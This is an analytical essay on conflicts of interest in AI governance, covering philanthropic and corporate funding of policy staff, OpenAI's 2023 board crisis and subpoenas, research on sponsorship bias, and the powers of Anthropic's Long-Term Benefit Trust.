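An organisation can have a conflict of interest because of its funding or holdings, even if none of its staff has a personal financial conflict. A research centre that gets nearly all its money from one donor has a reason not to upset that donor, and a foundation that holds shares in an AI company benefits if the company does well. These institutional conflicts are harder to manage than personal ones. A researcher who owns shares can leave a decision to her colleagues, but if one donor pays for the whole centre, her colleagues depend on that donor too.

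People on opposite sides of the AI debate say that funders influence policy in ways that benefit them, and both sides tend to call this regulatory capture. Critics of AI companies say that corporate money keeps regulation weak. Critics of the AI safety movement say that a billionaire donor paid for government staff who then promoted rules that suited a company he had invested in.

### What counts as capture

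In *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024), Wei, Ezell and colleagues count a policy as regulatory capture only if it goes against the public interest and results from industry's influence on policymakers. A good law that companies lobbied for therefore doesn't qualify. The economist George Stigler's classic 1971 theory was narrower, describing established companies that seek strict rules to keep out new competitors. Wei and colleagues also count cases where companies get rules weakened or blocked.

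The first condition is hard to apply because somebody has to say what the public interest is. In early 2024 Wei and colleagues asked AI policy experts in 17 interviews what regulation should achieve, and heard 14 different goals. Preventing harm came up in 15 interviews, but no other goal came up in more than seven.

The experts included congressional staff, academics, and people at think tanks and a foundation, but nobody then affiliated with a developer of general-purpose AI. Kevin Wei showed them a list of ways companies might influence policy and asked which mattered most at the time. These were the most common answers.

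| Channel | Interviews, out of 17 | What companies do |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 | Influence which problems officials think about, for example by presenting AI as a race with China |
| Advocacy | 13 | Lobby at private meetings, dinners and panels |
| Academic capture | 10 | Fund university labs and research centres, whose work then reaches officials |
| Information management | 9 | Withhold facts about their models, or publicise only the flattering ones |
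| Status | 7 | Benefit from officials' respect for executives and engineers |
| Media capture | 7 | Pay for sponsored articles and host events with news outlets |

The numbers count the interviews in which a channel came up and do not measure how much influence passes through it. The sample was not random, and a list of possible answers may have prompted some of the replies. Most interviewees did not think that companies had already captured American AI policy, though there was little AI regulation to capture at the time.

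Most of them expected capture to produce weak rules or none. Only three discussed companies using regulation against competitors, and one of those thought regulatory barriers hardly matter when a training run costs a billion dollars. Only one mentioned companies flooding officials with information, which fits what Tran and colleagues found in public comments.

Wei and colleagues studied only corporate influence, so their results can't show whether a philanthropic donor has captured anything. They acknowledge that other special interests can influence policy, and cite Ahmed's work on the AI safety community as an example. They also had a mild institutional conflict of interest. Wei was a fellow at RAND, gifts from RAND's supporters paid for the study, and RAND's chief executive, Jason Matheny, is a central figure in the main accusation against a philanthropic donor.

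### How outside money pays for public staff

Legislators accept staff paid by someone else because they have few experts of their own. Irwin (2026), in *Is a new job in Rep. Moran’s office a sign*, reported in October that no member of the House of Representatives appeared to employ anyone who worked only on AI. Nate Moran, a Texas Republican, was about to hire the first. Members usually get technical knowledge from committee staff, most of whom the majority party hires.

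The Horizon Institute for Public Service provides trained fellows to congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks at no cost to the hosts. Its director, Remco Zwetsloot, explained the process in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023). Horizon selects the fellows and trains them part-time for about ten weeks. The fellows then talk to potential hosts, and a placement goes ahead only if both sides want it. Horizon pays the fellow for one or two years, while the host supervises the work and agrees with the fellow on what it will be. In 2023 most fellows had a base salary of $105,000, and recent graduates received $70,000. Zwetsloot said Horizon did not want to pay so much that it attracted people who would never take a government salary afterwards.

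The Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 lets a federal agency borrow someone from a university, a state government or another eligible organisation (OPM, *Intergovernment Personnel Act*). The agency chooses the person. At the Department of the Interior (2021), for example, the office that wants the person drafts an agreement, and personnel and ethics officials review it. According to a guide by the federal Office of Evaluation Sciences (OES), borrowed experts remain employees of their home organisation and keep their benefits there. The agency can pay all, some or none of the cost. It directs the person's daily work, and the executive branch's ethics standards apply in full, according to Cusick's *Intergovernmental Personnel Act Summary* (2006) for federal ethics officials.

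The official guidance on the Act is about federal agencies, though journalists often describe the Act as the legal basis for fellows in Congress too. The distinction matters because it can affect who pays. Donors pay for a Horizon fellow in a senator's office, while taxpayers pay for a professor on loan to an agency if the agency refunds the full cost.

### Moskovitz, Open Philanthropy and Anthropic

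In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) was paying for more than a dozen AI fellows in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. Lazzaro (2023) summarised the report for *Fortune* in *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington*. Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, the main allies of then Senate majority leader Chuck Schumer on AI legislation, each had a fellow working on AI or a closely related subject. Richard Blumenthal, who had just proposed licensing for AI, had a fellow who came straight from OpenAI. Critics feared that the fellows would draw Congress towards long-term risks and away from rules that would restrain companies sooner.

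Lazzaro called this influence covert, which is only partly fair. Open Philanthropy had published the names and placements of all 15 members of its first class, in 2022. Ten worked on AI and five on biosecurity. Ten went to think tanks, three to federal agencies and two to Congress. One of those two, who joined Heinrich's office, had worked for the chipmaker Nvidia.

In April 2026, the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* added to the accusation. Jason Matheny, the founding director of CSET, held senior posts in the Biden White House from March 2021 to June 2022. Documents the newspaper obtained show that he used the Personnel Act to bring in Ben Buchanan, who ran CSET's project on AI and cybersecurity, to help with AI policy. Buchanan later played a leading part in restricting exports of advanced chips to China.

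Put together, the critics' argument runs roughly as follows.

1. Dustin Moskovitz was a main funder of Open Philanthropy and an investor in Anthropic.
2. Open Philanthropy paid for CSET and for fellows in public offices.
3. People from CSET and the fellowship worked on federal AI policy.
4. Some of that policy, especially the limits on chip exports, favoured Anthropic.
5. Moskovitz's money therefore shaped federal policy for Anthropic's benefit.

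Moskovitz and Cari Tuna supplied most of Open Philanthropy's money, and Moskovitz was also a major investor in Anthropic's first funding round, which raised $124 million in early 2021.

Open Philanthropy's payments are also well documented, but critics sometimes misdescribe them. It gave CSET $97 million between 2019 and 2021, nearly all of the centre's funding. The first class of fellows cost $2,869,940, according to Good Ventures' *Open Philanthropy Technology Policy Fellowship (2022)*. Taxpayers, however, paid for Buchanan's work at the White House. Georgetown kept paying his salary and benefits, and the federal government reimbursed it every month. He still had a tie to the donor, because he was only on leave from Georgetown and Open Philanthropy had funded the centre he came from.

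It is harder to say how much Horizon depends on Moskovitz. Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, a profile based on tax filings, lists $30.1 million in grants to Horizon between 2022 and 2024. Good Ventures gave $11.8 million (39 per cent). Another $14 million came through the National Philanthropic Trust and the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, which pass on money from other donors, and tax filings generally don't show who those donors are.

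Both organisations say that the funder stayed out of placements. Zwetsloot told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that he had run the project independently from the start, and that Horizon refuses money from donors who want to influence particular policies. Open Philanthropy's spokesman denied that the funder had an active role in screening, training or placing fellows, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation. The claim is more convincing for the later classes than for the first, which Open Philanthropy described on its website as "our Technology Policy Fellowship". Even if the separation were complete, the funder could still decide whether to renew its grants, and Horizon's staff would know that.

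Matheny, Buchanan and some of the fellows worked on AI policy, but the public record of what the fellows did is thin. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* found two Horizon profiles that mentioned work on export controls. It also reported that Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican who had hosted a fellow, introduced a bill to give American buyers priority for advanced chips. His office did not answer when the newspaper asked whether the fellow had helped with the bill. Horizon had placed nine fellows with congressional Republicans and six with Democrats. Some fellows had published essays against heavy regulation of AI, and one from the first class had helped run a federal programme that gave out Covid tests and masks.

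The export controls probably helped Anthropic by making it harder for Chinese competitors to get the best chips, but they helped OpenAI, Google and other American developers in the same way. Open Philanthropy also had ties to OpenAI, through a $30 million grant in 2017 that came with a board seat. Anthropic had not released a product when the first of these controls took effect in October 2022, and the newspaper's evidence that Anthropic wanted them is a letter from 2025. Congress did not enact Blumenthal's licensing proposal, so it can't have favoured anyone yet.

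The argument's biggest gap is between its fourth step and its conclusion. CSET researchers were recommending export controls on chipmaking equipment by early 2020, about a year before Anthropic existed, so the investment can't explain why they first took that view. Many people with no connection to Moskovitz wanted the controls for military reasons. Buchanan told the Washington Examiner that he had complied with every legal and ethics rule and "answered only to President Biden and the senior White House staff". He added that Presidents Biden and Trump had both used the Act to hire AI experts. The newspaper acknowledged that donors often support people who already agree with them.

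That last possibility would mean Buchanan took no instructions, but it doesn't answer the whole complaint, because a donor who funds only people with certain views can change which views officials hear without changing anybody's mind. In letters to federal agencies in 2024, Senator Ted Cruz made the stronger claim that large AI companies were using such staff to influence policy from inside the government and pursue an anti-competitive agenda. Nobody has published evidence of a company or donor directing a fellow in this way.

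Tim Stretton of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, says fellows should not work on policies in which their funder has an interest. His objection applies whether or not the funder got what it wanted. In response, Horizon told the newspaper that it takes no policy positions, that its donors hold a range of views, and that each host organisation decides what its fellow does.

Open Philanthropy had an institutional conflict from 2021, because its main donor, Moskovitz, owned part of Anthropic, a company that its grantees' advice could affect. The evidence does not show that the conflict changed a policy. In 2025 Moskovitz transferred his stake, by then reportedly worth about $500 million, to his charity to avoid the appearance of a conflict. This was a real sacrifice, and it removed most of his personal conflict, since he no longer gets richer when Anthropic's value rises.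 But the charity now has more to give away if Anthropic does well, and that institutional conflict would end only if the shares were sold.

### Eric Schmidt and the White House science office

Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, also paid for government staff while investing in AI. Winters (2022) described the case in *Playing Both Sides*, written for the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a group that campaigns for stricter rules on AI. Drawing on another Politico report, Winters wrote that Schmidt's philanthropic organisation, Schmidt Futures, had indirectly paid Marc Aidinoff's salary while he worked at the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. Aidinoff later became the office's chief of staff. The organisation had similar arrangements with other staff there, and the office's lawyers urged one person to withdraw from a fellowship funded by Schmidt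 Futures. Schmidt Futures said at the time that the office had long been short of money and that it was proud to help.

Schmidt had a more direct role in policy than Moskovitz. He chaired the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, an official expert panel whose members included executives from Google, Oracle and Amazon. The government withheld all 38 pages of his financial conflict disclosure from EPIC. He had invested in Rebellion Defense, which develops AI for the military, and in several other technology companies. The commission recommended large increases in federal spending on AI. It tried to keep its meetings and records closed until EPIC sued and a court ordered it to open them.

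Under the same test, the early steps of the argument are stronger for Schmidt than for Moskovitz. Schmidt was an investor, a funder of staff and the chair of an official panel at the same time, and the panel recommended spending that could go to companies like his. The commission claimed on Twitter that its work had inspired hundreds of bills, some of which had already become law. A panel has reasons to exaggerate its influence, but this is still more evidence of influence than anyone has shown for the Horizon fellows.

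The final inference is weak in this case too. Many people in Congress and the Pentagon wanted to spend more on AI to compete with China, regardless of what Schmidt owned. The science office also did not act as if he had captured it. In October 2022 it published the *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, which called for protecting people from discrimination by automated systems and letting them opt out in some cases. EPIC had complained six months earlier that federal policy neglected these rights. Schmidt had a serious conflict as chair of the commission, and his payments for White House staff gave the office an institutional conflict, but the evidence doesn't establish capture.

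### Corporate money and the 2026 election

Wei and colleagues cite a 2023 Politico report that Google, Microsoft and other technology companies were also funding congressional staff who worked on AI. The companies' interest is plainer than Moskovitz's, because AI laws would regulate them.

How such staff affect policy is less obvious. A former congressional staff member told Wei and colleagues that offices with more technical expertise are sometimes less likely to choose the most extreme forms of regulation. This might be because industry money has had its intended effect, or because people who understand the technology notice when a rule won't work. If the observation also holds for Horizon's fellows, they may have made some offices more cautious about regulation, the opposite of what many of their critics fear.

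Companies also pay for lobbyists. Lazzaro reported that Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent nearly $69 million on federal lobbying in 2022, on all subjects. Open Philanthropy had spent more than $330 million on preventing harm from future AI models, according to Semafor's *The new think tanks influencing AI policy in Washington*. The two figures are not comparable, since the second covers several years and includes a lot of research. Wei and colleagues cite a count in which industry had hired 85 per cent of the Washington lobbyists who worked on AI in 2023.

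Both sides then moved into elections. Leading the Future, a campaign group that opposes most state regulation of AI, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. Its backers included Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI. In February 2026 the AI company Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. Anthropic has commercial interests too, so its gift raises the same question as Brockman's. The company may sincerely want stricter rules and also expect to cope with them better than its competitors.

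The Democrats won control of Congress in November 2026. According to *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, Transformer's analysis of the results, the industry's campaign groups did poorly and the pro-safety groups did well, but AI did not seem to decide votes outside some local races and ballot measures. Transformer is funded by Coefficient Giving, so it has an institutional conflict in judging which side won. Given that conflict, its conclusion that AI seemed to decide few votes is more credible, because it gives the pro-safety groups little credit for their good results.

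The election is therefore fairly good evidence that a large budget doesn't guarantee the result its donors want, but poor evidence that campaign money has no influence. In a year when one party wins heavily, a group's record depends mostly on which candidates it supported. Money can also affect legislators who never face an opponent with a rich backer. One of Wei's interviewees said that when Andreessen Horowitz announced in 2023 that it would fund candidates, many elected officials took this to mean the firm opposed any regulation of general-purpose AI. If a legislator drops a bill for that reason, the election results won't show it.

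*Tech policy coalition calls for new Congress to set AI safety standards* (Dille, 2026), published two days after the election, reports on a request from the Chamber of Progress, whose funders include technology companies. A federal standard could be stricter than California's SB 53, or it could replace that law with something milder, even though a request for safety standards does not look like an attempt to avoid regulation. Another of Wei's interviewees suggested that large companies may want the law to require what they already do, so that only their competitors have to change. Finding out which applies here would require comparing the group's proposed text with existing state laws and with its funders' current practices.

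### OpenAI's subpoenas

These cases all depend on knowing who paid whom. In 2025, while Elon Musk was suing OpenAI over its plan to restructure, the company subpoenaed several non-profits that had criticised the plan, including Encode, the Midas Project and the Future of Life Institute. It wanted to know whether Musk was funding or coordinating its critics.

Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, made his subpoena public in October 2025. He said a sheriff's deputy had delivered it to his home and that OpenAI was seeking his private communications about SB 53, which Encode had co-sponsored. He denied that Musk funded Encode and accused OpenAI of using the lawsuit to intimidate critics. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, who also denied taking Musk's money, said OpenAI had asked for a list of the journalists, congressional offices and others his group had talked to about the restructuring.

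Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that Encode had filed a brief supporting Musk's side of the case. He said this raised fair questions about who was funding Encode and whether it was coordinating with Musk. Joshua Achiam, who led OpenAI's work on its mission, wrote publicly that the affair "doesn't seem great".

Each side had a reasonable principle. If Musk, who owns a rival AI company, had secretly paid for apparently independent criticism of OpenAI, a court and the public would have had good reason to want to know. The suspicion had some basis in at least one case, since DW had reported in 2023 that Musk was the Future of Life Institute's main funder. But people may stop giving to a group if its opponents can get their names. The US Supreme Court recognised this danger in 1958, when it refused to let Alabama obtain the membership list of the NAACP, the civil rights organisation.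 In 2021 it struck down a Californian rule that required charities to give the state the names of their major donors.

A narrow demand for information is easier to defend than a broad one. Encode had chosen to take part in the case, so asking whether Musk had paid for its brief was relevant. It is much harder to see why a lawsuit about OpenAI's structure required messages about a state safety bill, or a list of the journalists a critic had spoken to. It also matters who makes the demand, because a legislature that requires every group lobbying it to name its large donors treats friends and opponents alike, whereas a company chooses whom to subpoena.

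Anyone who wants to know who pays for industry-funded fellows, or for Horizon's fellows, should accept similar questions about groups they agree with. The public has the strongest claim to know who is paying when the money funds someone inside a government office, and a weaker claim when a group only publishes criticism.

### Whether funding changes conclusions

The best evidence on whether funding influences experts' conclusions comes from medicine. Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017) combined 75 papers that compared company-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with studies that had other sponsors. Company-sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to find that the sponsor's product worked (95 per cent confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37). If 60 out of 100 studies with other sponsors favoured a product, about 76 out of 100 company-sponsored studies would.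 Company-sponsored studies were also 1.34 times as likely to reach favourable overall conclusions. The reviewers rated the quality of the evidence as moderate for results and low for conclusions.

Study quality, as usually measured, did not explain the difference. Sponsored studies were about as sound as the others by most standard measures, and better at keeping patients and doctors from knowing who had received which treatment. But their conclusions matched their results less often. The bias may come from how a study is designed, such as which drug is compared with the new one, or from how the results are written up. Some of the difference could also have a cause other than bias, if companies pay for large trials mainly when a drug already looks promising. The reviewers nevertheless concluded that sponsorship leads to more favourable results.

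Later evidence is consistent with this but adds little certainty. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* found that 92 per cent of trials funded only by industry favoured the sponsor, compared with 80 per cent of those with mixed funding. It did not compare either group with fully independent trials.

Reviews of existing research are closer to what policy advisers write, because reviewers have to decide which studies to believe. *Relationship between Research Outcomes and Risk of Bias, Study Sponsorship* examined reviews of whether artificial sweeteners affect weight. Three of the four reviews sponsored by the sweetener industry reported favourable results, compared with one of 23 that had no industry sponsor. With only four sponsored reviews, the true difference could be anywhere from about twofold to more than a hundredfold.

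Research on technology companies has nothing as solid as the Cochrane review. Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues (2025), in *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research*, explain how bias could arise without anyone behaving badly. Suppose researchers in a field use various methods, and a company funds only those whose methods tend to produce results it likes, without ever interfering with their work. Those researchers publish more, win promotion and become editors and reviewers, and after some years findings across the field tend to favour the company. Bak-Coleman and colleagues call this industrial selection and cite heart research, where drug companies backed scientists whose methods tended to show that certain drugs were safe and effective.

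Their paper argues that a danger exists but does not measure its size. Some of its evidence is rough. For example, it compares the more than 1,000 people whom Meta's research blog lists as recipients of funding or fellowships with the 472 publications that acknowledge Meta's support. The gap suggests poor disclosure, but the two figures count different things, and some recipients may have published nothing relevant.

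*Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up with better data, covers 295 papers on social media in leading journals. In 49 per cent, at least one author had recently worked for, worked with or taken money from Meta, Google, Microsoft or X, but only 20 per cent of the papers disclosed a tie. Among the 227 papers whose authors declared no competing interests, 42 per cent had such a tie. Papers with ties were more common in research on why users share misinformation and rarer in research on how the platforms work. One would expect this if companies preferred to direct attention to their users, but it could also happen because they support researchers who were already interested in users, as Bak-Coleman and colleagues acknowledge. They did not test whether papers with ties reached conclusions more favourable to the companies.

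The evidence about drug companies is most relevant to AI policy when an AI company funds research on its own models, since it too has a product to sell and an obvious preference about the result. Even then, the figure of 1.27 does not apply. *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science* points out that researchers can pool drug trials because most declare their funding and many are similar in design. Reports on AI policy vary far more, and there is no agreed way to score whether one favours its funder.

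The medical evidence is least informative about philanthropic donors. The Cochrane review can't show whether foundations bias research, because a foundation-funded study would normally belong to its comparison group. The selection mechanism could still apply to foundations, since one that worries about AI risk will naturally fund people who share that worry. A foundation that also owns part of an AI company falls between the review's two groups, and no good study has examined how that ownership affects the work it funds.

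## Independence on the boards of AI companies

Directors and trustees have formal power inside AI companies and policy groups, unlike donors, who influence them from outside. AI companies usually describe some of their directors and trustees as independent, but this means little unless it is clear whom they are independent of and in what respect. A director can be free of the chief executive's control and still depend on an investor, or the reverse.

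### Five tests

Five tests cover most of what people want from an independent director or trustee. The person should have no stake in the company, so that they don't profit when its value rises, and should not work there. Their tenure should be secure, so that the managers they supervise can't remove them for asking awkward questions. They need access to information that the managers haven't selected. They also need a vote or veto that binds the managers and that nobody can easily reverse.

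Stock exchange rules on director independence mainly concern employment and pay. Under Nasdaq's rules, a director isn't independent if the company employed them in the past three years, or paid them more than $120,000 in any twelve months of that period for anything besides board service. Owning shares does not by itself disqualify a director. Nasdaq wants directors to be independent of the managers, and owning shares gives a director a reason to make the managers work hard for shareholders. At a company that promises to put humanity's interests first, owning shares also gives a director a reason to favour profit when it conflicts with that promise.

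A board member can pass one test of independence and fail another. A professor might own no shares, live on a university salary and hold a seat that nobody can take away, yet learn of a product launch from the news. A venture capitalist on the same board might see every document and have enough votes to replace the chief executive, but own a tenth of the company.

### Holden Karnofsky's seat at OpenAI

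In March 2017, Open Philanthropy granted $30 million to OpenAI, then purely a non-profit. The grant gave Open Philanthropy's executive director, Holden Karnofsky, a seat on OpenAI's board. According to Open Philanthropy's *OpenAI — General Support* (2017), he and one other director would jointly oversee OpenAI's safety and governance work. Open Philanthropy expected more benefit from this partnership than from the work it funded.

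Karnofsky did well on most of the tests. His employer, Open Philanthropy, paid his salary and received no equity in OpenAI. It also funded OpenAI, so OpenAI had more reason to please him than he had to please OpenAI. He planned to visit about once a week for staff meetings, far more contact than most outside directors have. His power was more limited, since he had only one vote on the full board.

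The grant page also disclosed that two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were technical advisers to Open Philanthropy and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. None of the five tests would detect these personal ties, because they gave OpenAI no control over Karnofsky's income, his board seat or what he could find out. The ties still created a conflict of interest by the Institute of Medicine's definition, because he had to supervise OpenAI's safety work while people close to him did research there.

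The ties may also have affected the grant itself. Open Philanthropy considered OpenAI and DeepMind the two organisations that best fitted its criteria, and wrote that this judgement rested largely on the views of its technical advisers. Two of those advisers worked at OpenAI. The grant page doesn't identify which advisers gave their views on this point, so a reader can't tell how much of the advice came from people with no connection to OpenAI. However, many people outside OpenAI would have named the same two organisations in 2017.

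Open Philanthropy argues in its *Relationship Disclosure Policy* that refusing every grant involving a personal connection would mean giving up some of its best opportunities, so its staff instead disclose relationships to whoever approves the grant. Disclosure is reasonable in a small field, and Open Philanthropy went further than the policy requires by publishing the ties on the grant page. But disclosure does less to resolve the conflict created by a board seat, which continues for years after the grant is approved.

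What Karnofsky achieved is hard to establish. Open Philanthropy planned to ask whether the partnership had made a concrete difference to OpenAI's actions. A participant in an online discussion, *What happened to the OpenPhil OpenAI board seat*, pointed out that any one director's effect is difficult to show because much of the work consists of conversations. Karnofsky left the board in 2021. By then his wife, Daniela Amodei, had helped found Anthropic, a competitor of OpenAI.

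### Helen Toner and the removal of Sam Altman

Helen Toner joined OpenAI's board in 2021. She worked at CSET and had earlier worked for its main funder, Open Philanthropy. OpenAI did not employ her, and its independent directors, including Toner, held no equity in the company.

In October 2023 CSET published *Decoding Intentions*, a paper by Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Toner about costly signals. These are promises or actions whose maker would lose something if they turned out to be insincere, which makes them more believable than ordinary statements. One example compared OpenAI with Anthropic. OpenAI had published a detailed account of GPT-4's risks, but the paper argued that the earlier release of ChatGPT had overshadowed this signal. Anthropic had delayed releasing its own model, Claude, which the paper treated as a costly signal of restraint that avoided the "frantic corner-cutting"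 ChatGPT appeared to have set off elsewhere.

The New York Times reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told Toner the paper was dangerous to the company, partly because the Federal Trade Commission was investigating OpenAI. In an email to colleagues, he wrote that any criticism from a director carries a lot of weight. Toner defended the paper as academic research into how the public can judge the intentions of countries and companies. Altman then talked to other directors about removing her. According to The New Yorker, some of them compared what he had told them and concluded that he had misrepresented their views to one another. A person familiar with Altman's side told the magazine that he had handled the attempt to remove her clumsily but had not tried to manipulate the board.

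On 17 November 2023 the board dismissed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Four of the six directors made the decision: Toner, the technology entrepreneurs Tasha McCauley and Adam D'Angelo, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever. They gave employees and investors very little explanation. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to resign, and Microsoft, the largest investor, offered them jobs. Altman returned four days later, after what *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) calls an unprecedented employee revolt and huge pressure from investors. Of the four directors who dismissed him, only D'Angelo stayed on the board.

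The two sides still disagree about what happened. In a podcast interview in May 2024, Toner said Altman had withheld information from the board for years and had sometimes lied to it. Her examples included the release of ChatGPT, which she said the board learned about on Twitter, and inaccurate accounts of the company's safety processes. She said that after the paper appeared, he also lied to other directors to try to remove her, but that they were already seriously discussing his dismissal.

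Altman said he disagreed significantly with her recollection. Two months earlier, he had said he should have shown more grace and care in dealing with a former director who he believed was harming OpenAI. Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, who joined the board after the crisis, rejected her claims in *The Economist*. They described Altman as forthcoming and wrote that ChatGPT had been a research project built on a model that had already been available for months.

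A law firm's review for the new board found that a breakdown in trust led to Altman's dismissal. According to OpenAI's summary of the review, concerns about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances did not cause it. The firm concluded that the old board had acted within its discretion, but that Altman's conduct did not require his removal. OpenAI published only the summary, so outsiders can't check either side's account against the full findings. The summary is consistent with Toner's complaint that the directors could not trust what Altman told them, but gives little support to the popular idea that they had discovered a specific danger.

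Toner had no stake in OpenAI and was not employed there, but by her account the board lacked access to information. The board had the legal authority to dismiss Altman, but its power to act lasted four days. Employees could leave and Microsoft could hire them, which would have left the board with little it could do. Many employees also stood to lose money if a planned sale of their shares fell through. The directors probably made their position worse by not explaining the dismissal, since employees had no evidence to weigh against their loyalty to Altman and their financial interest in his return.

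### Whether directors may criticise their own company

Altman's complaint about the paper reflects a common view of a director's duty of loyalty. Readers assume that a director has inside knowledge, so a director's criticism can do more damage with regulators, customers and recruits than the same words from an outsider. A director can also raise the problem privately with the board, which can question managers and replace them if necessary. On this view, public criticism is disloyal because it harms the organisation and achieves nothing that the director could not have achieved through the board.

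The usual reply is that a non-profit has no shareholders, so its directors owe loyalty to its mission. OpenAI's 2018 charter said that its "primary fiduciary duty" was to humanity. If honest public criticism makes AI safer, a director who offers it is serving that mission, even if the company loses customers as a result.

This disagreement came up again during the November crisis. The New York Times reported that OpenAI's leaders warned the directors that they would be violating their duties if the company fell apart. Toner replied that its destruction could be consistent with its mission. Her reply follows from the charter, although it sounds extreme. If OpenAI were making a catastrophe more likely, closing it might be the best thing its directors could do for humanity, but the charter can't be used to determine whether OpenAI was doing so.

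A director's duty of loyalty does not always require silence. American courts mostly apply this duty to directors who enrich themselves at the organisation's expense or misuse its confidential information, and the paper discussed events that were already public. The argument that directors should raise problems privately also assumes that they get accurate information, which Toner says her board did not.

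But the reply goes too far if it means that each director may decide alone what the mission requires. Boards decide by majority, and a director who had lost a vote could present almost any public attack as a service to humanity. Directors should probably be free to publish research and general warnings, as long as they don't disclose the organisation's confidential information. They have less reason to write comparisons of their own company with a competitor. In Toner's case, Imbrie and Daniels could have written that passage without her, and readers would not have had to wonder whether her board seat had affected the comparison.

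### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic gives a separate trust the power to choose most of its directors. *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes the trust as five financially disinterested people who select and remove part of the board. The trustees don't run Anthropic. They hold a special class of stock, Class T, that lets them elect directors but gives them no right to profits.

Morley, Berger and Simmerman explained the trust's design in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023). They had helped draft it as Anthropic's outside lawyers, so they know the rules well but are not neutral about their merits. Most trusts serve named beneficiaries, but this one serves the purpose of ensuring that Anthropic combines making a profit with developing advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit.

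Anthropic chose the first trustees. Since then, the trustees have chosen new ones by majority vote, after consulting the company's directors and chief executive. Trustees serve one-year terms, which *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) says they can renew without limit. This makes them more secure against the company than against one another, since a trustee who displeases the others may not get another term.

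The trustees can ask Anthropic for any information reasonably appropriate to their purpose. Anthropic can refuse to protect customers' confidential information, or if answering would involve clearly unreasonable cost or effort. It must also tell the trustees in advance about certain major actions. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) gives the transfer of a sufficiently capable model as an example.

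Christiano was one of the first trustees and left in 2024. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar joined in January 2026 (Anthropic, 2026) and has since moved to the company's staff. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) lists the four trustees in office at the end of October: Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative; Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. The fifth seat was vacant.

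#### What the trustees elect

In 2023 the trust could elect one of Anthropic's five directors, and that number was due to rise to three. The board later grew to seven, with four seats for the trust. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that the trustees had chosen Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, which gave the trust's appointees a majority.

That majority ended in May, when Jay Kreps, one of the trust's appointees, resigned. The trustees had not replaced him by 7 October. As loops points out, this left three directors elected by the trust and three by shareholders, and the chief executive, Dario Amodei, could break a tie. An earlier post, *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, had criticised the trust for being slow to fill another seat.

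A vacancy of a few months is not strong evidence that the trust is weak, because finding a good director takes time and the trustees could have filled the seat sooner if a dispute had arisen. But for much of 2026, the board did not have the four-to-three majority that Anthropic describes.

#### What the October 2026 filing left to the founders

On 26 October 2026, Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) kept the trust's power to elect and remove a majority of the board. It also created a single Class F share for a company owned by the seven co-founders. That share carries 50.1 per cent of the vote on matters that go to shareholders generally, including the election of the directors whom the trust doesn't choose. The founders can therefore elect three directors, and the trust can elect four.

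The founders' power doesn't depend on how much of Anthropic they own. Issuing more stock can't dilute the Class F share, and Lichtenberg calculates that the founders could give away 98 per cent of their equity and still keep that share. They also own ordinary shares, about 240 million each, so their total share of the vote exceeds 50.1 per cent. If a majority of the founders can't agree on how to vote the Class F share, its votes split in the same proportions as those of ordinary shareholders. The Class F share lapses after 90 days with fewer than three founders still at the company.

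Founder control of this kind is common. Lichtenberg cites figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter showing that 15 of the 31 technology companies that went public in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of stock. Anthropic's trust is much more unusual. Because the trust controls most of the board seats, Nasdaq treats Anthropic as a "controlled company" and exempts it from the requirement for an independent nominating committee. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, Anthropic used the exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on that committee. The trustees must notify the same committee before they appoint a new trustee.

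According to Popular AI's *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (2026), the trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy. But Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, describes the trust as able to block important decisions. The two descriptions may be compatible, since trustees given advance notice of a decision could ask the directors they elected to stop it, and could replace any who refused. However, those directors owe their duties to Anthropic and would have to agree that stopping the decision was right.

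#### Who can change the trust's powers

In 2023, Morley and colleagues described three ways to amend the trust's powers. The trustees could agree on a change with the shareholders or, until the trustees gained the power to elect most of the board, with the directors. A large enough majority of shareholders could also make a change without the trustees' consent. The required majority was to grow over time, as Anthropic's technology became more powerful. The three lawyers called this last option a failsafe that protects shareholders from the trustees.

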